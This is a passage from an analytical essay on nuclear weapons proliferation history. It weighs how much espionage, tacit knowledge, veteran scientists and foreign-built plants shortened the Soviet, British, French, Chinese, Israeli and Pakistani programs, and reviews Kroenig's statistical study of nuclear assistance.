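The gap between a forecast date for the first Soviet bomb and the actual test in 1949 can include the forecaster's error as well as the time saved by espionage. Suppose a forecaster had predicted 1954, and the Soviets could have built a bomb on their own in 1951. The forecast was five years off, but espionage saved only two of those years. The other three were the forecaster's error. Nobody can separate the two without knowing when the Soviets would have built a bomb without espionage, which is the date the forecast was supposed to provide.

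The forecasters' errors were understandable. Holloway notes that the United States knew very little about Soviet progress in the late 1940s, and that American estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb differed widely. Shamberg thinks the experts underestimated Soviet physicists, the arms industry, and Stalin's ability to concentrate resources and frighten people into working harder. He does not mention spying among the things they misjudged. Peierls adds that many Western scientists knew better than the politicians and soldiers, because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the purges of 1937 cut off contact. Groves also misjudged the supply of uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviets searched for more and found it.

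Soviet planners, by contrast, expected the bomb too early. In June 1946 the government ordered the Sarov laboratory to produce experimental bombs by September 1947. In February 1948 it admitted that unforeseen difficulties had made this impossible and moved the deadline for the plutonium bomb to March 1949. The bomb was finished two years later than originally planned. The error in a forecast therefore does not measure the effect of spying, since by that measure spying would have delayed the Soviet bomb by two years.

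### The saving as a share of the time

Saving two years shortens a short program proportionally more than a long one, so comparisons with other countries need a percentage. This percentage is the time saved divided by the time the program would have taken without espionage, which is the actual time plus the time saved. The Soviets took four years from the start of their crash program in August 1945. If espionage saved two years, the program would have taken six years without it, and the saving was 2 ÷ 6, or 33%.

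Counting from September 1942, when Stalin ordered the first small project, the actual time was about 6.9 years, and every share is smaller.

| Time saved | Share, counting from August 1945 | Share, counting from September 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 years | 27% | 18% |
| 2 years | 33% | 22% |
| 3 years | 43% | 30% |

The later starting date is better for judging how much stolen information speeds up a program that already has money and political support, because it leaves out the years when Kurchatov was reading the spies' reports with a small staff and almost no uranium. The war and the lack of materials delayed the project more in those years than any lack of knowledge did, so the percentages based on the earlier date are lower partly because they include delays that no document could have shortened.

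After Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in detail in June 1945, the Soviet Union still took four years and two months to test its copy.

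## Why did programs that held the design still have to relearn so much?

The Soviet Union spent most of those four years producing plutonium, but its weapon designers also spent much of that time working on a bomb that Fuchs had already described to them. MacKenzie and Spinardi's influential 1995 explanation is that weapons design depends partly on tacit knowledge, which anyone who has only the documents must learn again. The evidence suggests that lacking this knowledge delays a program but doesn't permanently stop it. Some of the relearning also had simpler causes, such as missing papers or designers who didn't want to copy.

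### The argument in four steps

MacKenzie, a sociologist, and Spinardi were writing about disarmament. A group of American defense scholars had compared nuclear weapons to fire, as a discovery that nobody could undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this might be wrong, and their reasoning went as follows:

1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
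2. People pass on tacit knowledge by working together. Anyone without that contact has to re-create it.
3. There is no reason in principle why re-creating it should be easier than creating it the first time.
4. People lose skills that they don't practice.

If every state stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, anyone who later wanted one would have to reinvent part of it, even if they had all the old diagrams. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

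The first three steps also apply to a country that steals a design. Its engineers are likely to find the work hard to repeat, and their copy is likely to differ somewhat from the original, because people who re-create a skill may do the job differently.

The third step is the most doubtful, because repeating the work was easier than doing it first in at least one respect. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves pointed out that later programs knew both uranium and plutonium bombs had worked, so they could safely concentrate on one material and one design.

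### How Los Alamos outgrew its plans

Before Los Alamos opened, physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures. But knowing the basic idea still left more work than a small laboratory could do.

The planners expected a small laboratory. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. By 1945 the technical staff numbered about 3,000, roughly seventy times Manley's total.

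Much of the growth came from practical problems the physicists had not foreseen. They had assumed the military could supply a gun for the gun-type bomb, but no existing gun met their needs, and Los Alamos had to design most of it. Implosion involved the physics of fluids, which they knew less well. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, their early work on implosion was too mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, an experienced British specialist, joined them and supplied most of the simple intuitive ideas they had been missing.

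Taylor seems to have brought tacit knowledge in person, but the growth of the staff is weaker evidence that such knowledge was needed. Los Alamos also took on purifying plutonium, which added staff without making the design any harder. And much of what the staff learned about metals, explosives and electronics could have been written in reports. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that the physicists might only have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields. They thought the historical record counted against this, but only tentatively, because the historians who wrote it had not been asking that question.

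Los Alamos was discovering how to build a bomb. A country with the lab's files would still have had a lot of work to do, but it wouldn't have needed to repeat all of its discoveries.

### What designers said about their own work

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, American designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines that simulated a nuclear explosion. With such programs, one would expect explicit knowledge to have replaced skill in weapons design if it could do so anywhere.

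The computer programs that bomb designers used left out important pieces of physics, and designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the bomb's actual yield. They relied on judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust, which they had acquired by working with senior designers and by seeing their own designs through to a test. One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic."

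Manufacturing had the same problem. A 1987 report to Congress from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, stated that "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication." The report was about the United States remaking its own weapons from its own papers, often with experienced workers. A foreign country with a copy of those papers would have had more gaps to fill.

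The people making these statements had an interest in the matter, since many weapons scientists opposed a ban on nuclear testing and argued, among other things, that computers could not replace tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the computer specialists they interviewed, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

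An episode from the Cold War also supports the designers. During a voluntary three-year halt to testing that began in 1958, laboratory staff came to trust their calculations more, especially after some of the senior people left. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of aging on some weapons.

Interviewees said that a new designer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. Two of them estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s total at about seventy. Dennis writes that the country had only fifty even at the height of the Cold War, fewer than the peak the interviewees remembered.

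A country can build its first bomb without spending ten years training designers. In April 1943 the United States had no experienced bomb designers, and it tested a bomb 27 months later. The designers of the 1980s were learning to make compact hydrogen bombs, which military requirements had pushed close to the point where a small change could make them fail. Simpler bombs leave more room for error. One interviewee said that "much of the physics of nuclear weapons is quite forgiving."

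### The Soviet copy

The Soviet project fits both predictions. No one from the Manhattan Project joined it, so its designers had only documents to work from. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the weapons laboratory, someone asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number.

The scientists knew little about mass production, so in 1948 the project appointed an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy. Another senior engineer took charge of the bomb's electrical system. The finished bomb was very close to the American one, but participants said it had "minor differences," which Holloway tried and failed to identify.

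But tacit knowledge explains only part of this work. The team spent some of it checking the papers, a step it could have skipped if an ally had shared them openly.

Dennis writes that the Soviets had to reinvent the Americans' tacit knowledge, but for some processes, such as reprocessing, they had to reinvent the explicit knowledge as well. We therefore can't judge from their difficulties with those processes how much tacit knowledge a complete set of American procedures would have left out.

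The explosives are a better example, because Soviet engineers had the spies' information about the implosion bomb and still needed considerable effort to make charges of the required quality. But even here, their main source was a theoretical physicist, who may not have known or written down everything the people in the workshops did.

### The failures at Livermore

Livermore's designers had no reason to distrust the papers they received from Los Alamos, and staff with the right security clearances could read all of them. The US government opened Livermore, in California, in September 1952, after campaigners argued that the weapons program needed new people and ideas.

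Only a few of Livermore's first recruits had designed a nuclear weapon. About forty people from the University of California at Berkeley formed the core, and about half of them were physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Edward Teller had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but mainly on ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, the laboratory's first director, later said that the leaders of Los Alamos had behaved correctly and provided some technical help. But Los Alamos staff resented Teller's criticism of their laboratory, so the two groups found it hard to work together in person, and Livermore, which had the documents, got only limited help from the people who had written them.

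Livermore conducted its first two tests in Nevada in the spring of 1953. Tom Ramos, who has written a book about the laboratory, tells the story in Physics and History's *Oops, Livermore fizzles* (2020). Teller wanted to test a bomb that used a uranium compound instead of uranium metal. York thought the laboratory needed testing experience, and this idea seemed as good as any.

Livermore's first device exploded on 31 March with the force of about 80 tons of TNT, when its designers had expected about 1,000. The explosion should have vaporized the 300-foot tower holding the device, but the bottom of the tower was still standing afterwards.

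The second device failed on 11 April. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had opposed creating a second laboratory. According to Physics and History's *Koon* (2020), he now asked, "Where are the new ideas?" He also urged the government to limit Livermore to making measurements at Los Alamos's tests. A year later Livermore's first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. The laboratory had its first successful test in March 1955, thirty months after it opened.

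Dennis takes Livermore's first two test failures as a sign of how hard it is for capable people to make a bomb even when they can read all the secret documents. But he acknowledges that Livermore was trying to build weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos. The failures are therefore weak evidence about copying, because they don't show whether Livermore's staff could have reproduced a Los Alamos bomb from the documents.

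The failures may not have been due to a lack of skill. Replying to a reader of his article in Physics and History, Ramos wrote that one big problem was a lack of data on how the uranium compound behaved under pressure. Physicists at RAND, a research organization, had made extensive calculations to fill the gap, and Richard Feynman had struggled with the same question during the war. The missing data were explicit knowledge, and Los Alamos did not have them either. Better judgment could still have helped, because an experienced designer might have been more wary of a bomb that depended on those data.

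Other countries did better on their first attempts. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, every known first test by a foreign program seemed to have worked, and they admitted that this counted against a strong version of their argument. The Soviet team had access to far fewer documents than Livermore, but it copied a proven design and its first bomb worked. The difficulty of the design may therefore have mattered more than the designers' lack of experience.

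### Skills a country can buy or already has

Some skills become easier to acquire with time. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build their own without one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington. Today a company can order a particle accelerator from a manufacturer, just as a biology laboratory can buy a PCR machine. The manufacturer's staff still need to know how to build the machine, but the buyer only has to learn to use it.

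Weapons programs have benefited from the same change. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked at Iraq to find out whether such purchases removed the need for tacit knowledge. International inspectors had examined Iraq's program after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had plenty of money, a large technical workforce, and a lot of imported equipment, but it still had no finished design after about fifteen years. Two analysts who studied the program blamed a shortage of skilled people.

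Iraq is also an imperfect test, because it lacked the material for a bomb and would have had to wait even if the design had been ready. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Iraq's enrichment plants never produced enough uranium.

Countries can also draw on skills from other work. Khariton and Zeldovich had studied conventional explosives during the war, which helped them when they turned to implosion. People who run nuclear power plants learn to handle radioactive metals and to predict how neutrons behave in them. Dennis adds that many American physicists of the 1930s had learned practical electronics by building amateur radios. A program with no contact with foreign bomb designers can therefore still have many of the skills it needs.

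A country might also need less skill if it wanted only a crude weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen material could make one. He later put his name to a more cautious assessment that such a group would need specialists in several fields and hands-on experience. Nobody is known to have tried. The large past programs may have done more design work than necessary because they wanted to go on to better weapons and because a failed test would have wasted very expensive material.

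### How much delay?

A missing skill can cost very little time. Carrigan estimates that not knowing about the gloves probably cost Iran's centrifuge engineers some weeks.

A bomb program has many such problems, and the total delay depends on how many of them people can work on at once. Suppose a program has 60 problems and a team needs three weeks to solve each one (these numbers are invented). One team would take 180 weeks, or about three and a half years. Ten teams could finish in 18 weeks if no problem depended on the answer to another. A country with enough engineers can therefore shorten the delay by adding staff, as both Los Alamos and Khariton's laboratory did.

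MacKenzie and Spinardi declined to estimate how long it takes to design a bomb. In nearly every program, they explained, designers worked while others produced the fissile material, so we cannot infer from the date of the first test how long the design alone would have taken. Programs also differed in urgency and resources.

The dates of three weapons laboratories still give a rough idea. Sarov's dates come from the Soviet history above, and its period ends when the designers solved their problems with the copy. The other two end with a successful test.

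| Laboratory | Design information at the start | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | The basic idea, but no tested design | April 1943 – July 1945 | 27 |
| Sarov | Spies' descriptions of the American bomb | April 1946 – January 1949 | 33 |
| Livermore | Los Alamos's documents | September 1952 – March 1955 | 30 |

Sarov took about 21 months if we count from the spring of 1947, when its research laboratories began work. All three laboratories therefore needed roughly two to three years, whether or not they started with a design.

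The documents may still have saved time, because the laboratories worked under different conditions. Los Alamos had an exceptional group of scientists and almost unlimited support, Sarov was working in a country recovering from the war, and Livermore chose unusually difficult designs. The two laboratories that had documents each took more than a few months to produce a working bomb, but less than the ten years it takes to train a modern designer.

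Livermore could draw on the existing American stock of uranium and plutonium, so its thirty-month delay did not include waiting for material. A country that bought or stole enough material might face a similar delay if it chose an equally ambitious design, and probably a shorter one if it copied a bomb that had already worked.

The delay also seems to be longest for the first bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the change faster than the Americans had. Those countries knew a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had doubted for years, but by then they also had their own experienced teams.

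MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction. How much a lack of that knowledge slows a program depends on which job lacks it. In the Soviet Union the plutonium was ready last, so the skills that most affected the test date were those needed to run the reactor and the reprocessing plant. Fuchs's description of the weapon could not help with those skills.

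## How much more did experienced people and equipment bring than documents?

Four later programs received help from experienced people or equipment, which Fuchs's papers could not provide. Britain employed scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union gave China parts for its plants and trained its engineers, France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and China sent Pakistan enriched uranium and technicians along with a weapon design. All four countries took longer to get a bomb than the Soviet Union, which had received mostly documents from its spies.

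Countries that need whole plants from abroad usually have little industry, so they would have been slow anyway. The events inside each program are better evidence than its length. They suggest that foreign-built plants probably saved some countries years, and that the British scientists saved Britain less time than they had hoped.

### How long each program took

France is in the table as a comparison, because it had the least help of the six countries that followed the United States.

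| Country | Main help | Start | First weapon | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | British scientists as partners | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Stolen documents | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | A few scientists with wartime experience of producing fissile material | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Soviet plant parts, plant designs and training | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
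| Israel | French-built reactor and reprocessing plant, training, weapon design | 1957 | 1967 | 10 |
| Pakistan | Chinese weapon design, enriched uranium, technicians | 1974 | 1990 | 16 |

The start dates come from a chronology by MacKenzie and Spinardi, who mark those for China, Israel and Pakistan as approximate. Each is roughly when a government had decided to build a bomb and work had begun, so the dates leave out earlier research. The end date is the country's first test, except for Israel and Pakistan. Israel has never announced a test and Pakistan did not test until 1998, so the table uses the years in which Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, thinks they first assembled a weapon. He admits that such dates involve "some guesswork." MacKenzie and Spinardi put Israel's first weapon a year later.

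Researchers often disagree about when countries' nuclear activities took place, so *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists plausible alternatives to the dates it gives for 31 countries. Using the alternative dates can greatly change a program's calculated length.

| Country | Other possible start | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1942, when Stalin ordered a small project | 7 |
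| Britain | 1944, when planning for postwar atomic research began | 8 |
| France | 1945, when scientists came home from wartime atomic work | 15 |
| China | About 1959, when the Soviet Union began to withdraw its help | 5 |
| Israel | 1959, when Kroenig's list has French help beginning | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972, when Zulfikar Ali Bhutto could act on his nuclear plans | 18 |

The later date for China fits a Carnegie Endowment (2013) book review, which says the country conducted a test after "about half a decade." Zhang, in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, starts in 1955, as MacKenzie and Spinardi do. The date for Pakistan comes from Christine Fair, who explains that Bhutto had to wait until military rule ended.

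France's rank depends the most on the choice of start date. In the first table it ties with Britain for second place among the six countries that followed the United States. If every country is timed from the earliest date in either table, France drops to fifth, behind China and Israel. Pakistan is last whichever dates are used. Choosing a start date for France can therefore make help seem to have made no difference (1955) or a large one (1945).

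### What the British scientists remembered

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, in many of its divisions. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the partnership, and the British had left their written records behind, as their agreement with the Americans required. At home they wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating the work of Los Alamos. Fuchs was especially useful because he remembered more than the others, thanks to his work for the Soviets, and he alone had taken papers with him.

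Dennis points out that the British and Soviet programs had the same source, Fuchs. He worked on the British program himself, while the Soviets had his documents. The Soviets finished in four years and the British in five.

The comparison between the Soviet and British projects is less informative because the two governments did not try equally hard. Stalin gave the people running his project whatever they asked for. The British project had less to spend on producing fissile material, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff to it.

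The British scientists also knew less than Britain needed. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but people remember mainly what they did themselves, and none of them had worked on some parts of the project. None of them knew how to make crucibles that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. They had to work out much of the chemistry of polonium, which the bomb's trigger required. They also had to repeat experiments because they had left the records of the numerical results in New Mexico. Part of what Britain lacked was therefore explicit knowledge that documents could have supplied.

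Planners in 1944 expected Britain's program to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 it had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked only on weapons. Los Alamos had reached about 3,000 technical staff. If both weapons staffs grew steadily from zero, Britain used about 2,500 person-years over five years and Los Alamos about 3,400 over 27 months. Britain would then have saved roughly a quarter of the labor but no time. The two countries counted staff differently, so the real saving in labor could have been larger or close to zero.

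Britain's bomb was not a copy of the American one, either. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon and planned to finish assembly in flight. They then worried that assembling it in flight might accidentally set off a chain reaction. In September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed the design, and the team changed it again in 1951. Some of the extra work came from this safety requirement and would have been necessary even if the scientists had remembered everything.

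A better memory of the design might not have brought the test forward by much. In the final year the team was still solving problems with the supply of plutonium and polonium, as well as with the explosives and the firing circuit.

### France without weapon designers

France had nobody who had designed a bomb, though several French scientists had worked on producing fissile material in the wartime atomic project. In a Nuclear Museum interview, a historian says these scientists returned to France around the end of the war, against General Groves's wishes, and helped found the country's atomic program. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that the French tried to copy another country's bomb.

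Britain and France are the best pair in the first table for judging how much time experienced designers saved. They were European countries of similar size, both chose a plutonium implosion bomb, and both took five years. On that evidence, Britain's experienced designers saved it no time.

But France started later and with more already in place. It had spent a decade on atomic research before 1955, while Britain had to build much of its nuclear industry after 1947. France also had more to repair after the war. In *Political Designs*, the historian Gabrielle Hecht writes that the German occupation left more than half the railroad network unusable, and that France could not afford separate reactor programs for its atomic energy commission and its electricity company.

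Some of the French delay was political. Many people in France opposed a bomb or thought that only a superpower could build one. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the second belief, and the French government committed to a bomb in 1954. The project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting plutonium production, and about three times as many two years later. A more determined government could have started sooner. So we can't count the decade from 1945 to 1955 as time that British-style help would have saved, although some of the reactor work done in those years was necessary for the bomb.

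The British veterans probably saved their country some time, since they knew which design to aim for and could train others. But the dates offer little evidence that they saved a full year.

### China's plants

Moscow helped China a great deal with fissile material and very little with the weapon, almost the reverse of the help the Soviet Union had received from its spies.

The Wilson Center counts six nuclear agreements between China and the Soviet Union from 1955 to 1958. They covered uranium mining, the training of Chinese students in the Soviet Union, a research reactor and a cyclotron. Thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers received training. According to Kroenig, the Soviet Union also supplied key parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan between 1958 and 1960.

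The Soviet Union had also promised China a bomb. Shen and Xia's *Between aid and restriction* describes how the 1958 Taiwan crisis alarmed Soviet leaders, and how Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the promise in June 1959. The last nuclear advisers had left by August 1960. Chinese designers remembered the Soviet weapon specialists as "mute monks who would read but not speak." Two of the specialists left behind shredded papers on implosion that the Chinese could still read and use.

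China's first bomb used enriched uranium, so the Soviet parts for the Lanzhou enrichment plant probably helped with the slowest step. Shen concludes that Soviet aid had helped China set up an entire nuclear industry, and that the end of the aid was a serious setback but came far too late to stop the program.

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* instead concludes that China had not depended on Soviet aid, citing Liu and Liu's finding that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet withdrawal. That conclusion does not follow, because by 1959 China had already received four years of training and some of its equipment. The finding shows how well China managed without *further* help, but it is little evidence of how China would have done with no Soviet help at all.

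The Chinese also did a great deal of the work themselves. Several hundred thousand people worked on the program, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from political interference. The test came three years before the original target date.

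Hymans argues that those three years mattered far more than usual. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many scientists to work on farms. If the bomb had not been ready by then, China would probably still not have had one ten years later. Hymans uses this to show the value of good management, but the same reasoning applies to Soviet aid. If the aid saved even two years, then without it China would have had to finish the bomb during the upheaval, so the aid could have saved a decade or more in total.

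### Israel's reactor

In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Over the next seven years France built Israel a large reactor to produce plutonium and a plant to extract the plutonium, both at Dimona. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010) reports that France also handed over a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis observe French tests. Kroenig writes that Israel is widely believed to have built its first weapon by 1967.

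No other country in the table received as much help with every part of the job as Israel, which still took eight to ten years. One reason is that a plant takes time to build, whoever builds it, and French help lasted until 1965. China's research reactor took two years and four months to build under Soviet supervision, longer than the Soviet Union had needed for either its experimental reactor or its first production reactor. A government that already had engineers and was willing to spend almost anything could build faster than one waiting for a foreign supplier.

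France's help therefore probably mattered because Israel could not have built such plants nearly as fast alone. Kroenig compares Israel with Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union and China for similar help in the 1960s. Both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb. But Egypt may not have wanted one as badly, and Kroenig's own list of transfers includes French help to Egypt with reprocessing in 1980. The comparison makes it more plausible that French help saved Israel years, but it doesn't show how many.

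### The argument over Pakistan

Pakistan had nearly every kind of help. A. Q. Khan, an engineer who later sold nuclear equipment abroad, brought home information stolen from the European enrichment company where he had worked. According to Kroenig, China provided a weapon design, highly enriched uranium and enrichment technology between 1981 and 1986. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. American officials told reporters that the design was for a missile warhead that China had tested in 1966.

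Kroenig, citing a book by the journalist Gordon Corera, writes that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing an implosion weapon without the Chinese design. Dennis thinks the Chinese gift had "minimal effect" on how fast Pakistan got its bomb, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build one.

Both could be right, because the design could have been very hard to produce and still have saved no time if Pakistan was waiting for enriched uranium anyway. But Dennis also reports that the gift, in 1982, included enough enriched uranium for two bombs. If so, Pakistan had a proven design and the material to build it, yet Kroenig dates its first weapon to 1990, eight years later. Livermore, which could also draw on existing material, needed thirty months for its first successful test.

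A shortage of skill may explain the eight years. According to an account quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi, Pakistan took "several years to master an implosion system" even with the design, and an American official remarked that having a recipe doesn't mean "you can make a cake on the first try." Pakistan's leaders may also have been unwilling to use up the Chinese uranium before they could make their own, or may have put off assembling a weapon for political reasons. It is also possible that the weapon existed before 1990, in which case the delay was shorter than eight years.

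None of this evidence supports Dennis's conclusion as strongly as he suggests. The Pakistanis still had years of learning ahead of them after they received the Chinese design, but it may still have saved them a lot of time. The nearest guide to how long they would have taken without it is Iraq, which was also buying equipment abroad at the time and had no finished design after about fifteen years. If Pakistan would have struggled as much as Iraq, the Chinese design saved it years, but if its designers were more like India's, who tested a device ten years after their project began, the design could have saved little time.

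The evidence on both sides is also thin. Dennis relies partly on newspaper reports of Khan's claims and warns that they may not be trustworthy. Kroenig reports what others believe about a design program that never had to run without help. His argument that the technicians mattered is stronger than his argument that the design did. Running an enrichment plant takes a lot of practice, Pakistan needed that practice to supply its own uranium, and the Chinese technicians stayed until the work was finished.

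### Why the programs with the most help were the slowest

In the first table, countries that had more help took longer, with France as the exception. Most of this pattern is more likely due to other differences between the countries than to foreign help slowing programs down, though help can have that effect.

The Soviet Union, Britain and France had strong physics, large industries and many engineers before they started. China, Israel and Pakistan had less of all three, and they asked for plants because they could not easily build their own. Even if they took longer to develop weapons, that would not show that receiving plants slowed them down.

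Priority and access to material also matter. The Soviet project could take workers and electricity from the rest of the economy, and it had the uranium from Germany. Budgets probably explain less than one might expect, since Hymans found that the countries that succeeded started out poorer, on average, than those that failed.

When a program began also makes a large difference. Hymans calculates that successful projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about 17 if they began later. MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates give nearly the same figure for the earlier group. The six early programs in the table and India's ten-year program took 46 years in total, an average of 6.6. Pakistan took 16 years, much longer than Britain's five, but that was ordinary for its period.

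Hymans blames bad management for the slowdown. He argues that leaders in many developing countries interfered in technical decisions and rewarded loyalty over competence, while the early programs mostly left their scientists alone. He thinks a well-run project can use foreign help to go much faster, but a badly run one often can't. Secrecy may have added to the delay. Every program after China's was covert, so managers had to hide their purchases and buildings as well as get them working.

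Countries that started at about the same time make a fairer comparison. China, Israel and India all began between 1955 and 1964 and took nine or ten years. Kroenig does not count India as a recipient of *sensitive nuclear assistance*, his term for help from another state with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. The term excludes research reactors and ordinary scientific cooperation, so India may still have had foreign help. Hymans also thinks India had better institutions than most developing countries. Among the countries that began in the 1970s, South Africa, which Kroenig also doesn't count as a recipient, took eight years, half as long as Pakistan. But South Africa had more industry, and Mackenzie and Spinardi note that it took some short cuts toward a crude weapon.

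Even the better comparisons don't show that assisted countries finished sooner than others, but they make it unlikely that help could shorten a program to a year or two. In the first table, every country after the United States took at least four years, whether it had documents, veterans or a foreign-built plant.

The evidence from inside the programs is also sound, because it does not depend on comparing countries' totals. For example, the Soviets could have obtained plutonium sooner with a working plant from an ally, but not with a better description of the bomb.

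The tables include only countries that built a bomb. Of the ten projects that Hymans counts as starting after 1970, only three produced one, and some of the others also had foreign help.

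## What do statistical studies of nuclear assistance show?

The countries that built a bomb differed in too many ways for a comparison of their programs to isolate the effect of foreign help. Political scientists have therefore compared every country in the world, year by year, using statistical models to allow for differences in wealth, industry and security. In the study that bears most directly on foreign help, Kroenig found that countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance were several times more likely than others to get a bomb in a given year. But only three countries in his data received such help and then built a bomb, and all three had help with plants. His result also measures how likely countries were to get a bomb, not how much sooner they got one.

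### Twelve recipients and three bombs

For each country in each year from 1945 to 2000 (a "country-year"), Kroenig recorded whether the country got its first nuclear weapon that year and whether it had ever received sensitive nuclear assistance. He counted a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it.

Nine countries got their first weapon in that period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received help beforehand. Nine other countries had received help by 2000 but had no bomb.

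| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | None by 2000 |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | None by 2000 |
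| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | None by 2000 |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | None by 2000 |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | None by 2000 |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None by 2000 |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | None by 2000 |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | None by 2000 |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | 2006 |

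A quarter of the recipients had a bomb by 2000, compared with about 4% of other countries (six of roughly 140). That comparison isn't fair, because many of the other countries could not have built a bomb and many never tried.

The three successful recipients took six, eight and 16 years from the first help to the first weapon, and North Korea later took nine. These periods resemble the residual delay, but more help arrived during them.

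### How the model compares countries

Kroenig used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive under different treatments. In his study, the *hazard* is the chance that a country without the bomb gets it in a given year. The *hazard ratio* is the hazard for countries with help divided by the hazard for countries without help.

Each time a country got the bomb, the calculation compares that country with all those that still had none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 countries have no bomb and five of them have received help. If help made no difference, recipients would account for about one new bomb in 20. If they account for one in three, each recipient is about 9.5 times as likely as each of the others to be next. The five recipients then have a combined weight of 5 × 9.5 = 47.5 and the other countries have 95, so the recipients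 have a third of the total.

The full model makes the same comparison while holding other characteristics constant:

hazard with help = hazard without help × e^β

The coefficient β comes from the data, and e^β is the hazard ratio. The model assumes that help multiplies the hazard by the same number every year, but the hazard itself can rise or fall over time.

Kroenig controlled for income per person, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade. He counted a country as having industrial capacity if it made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. The intervals in the table are calculated from his coefficients and standard errors.

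| Comparison | Countries | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, no controls | 156 | 28 | 4.3 to 179 |
| All states, with controls | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| States with weapons programs, with controls | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched country-years | 48 | 13 | 1.7 to 96 |

He reports that the hazard is 711% higher in the second result and 338% higher in the third, or 8.1 and 4.4 times as high.

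For the 18 states with weapons programs, the coefficient on assistance is 1.478, with a standard error of 0.694, which gives a hazard ratio of 4.4 (e^1.478). The 95% interval for the coefficient (1.96 standard errors either side) is 0.118 to 2.838, which corresponds to hazard ratios of 1.1 to 17. A ratio of 1 would mean that assistance made no difference, so the interval only just excludes no effect.

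The ratio falls from 28 to 4.4 as the comparison becomes fairer. A country that already has a weapons program wants a bomb, or at least the option of one, so 4.4 is the best guide to whether help makes a program more likely to succeed. However, the intervals overlap so much that the drop from 8.1 to 4.4 could be due to chance.

A country's own industry mattered more than foreign help. Among the 18 states, those with industrial capacity had about 26 times the hazard of those without it.

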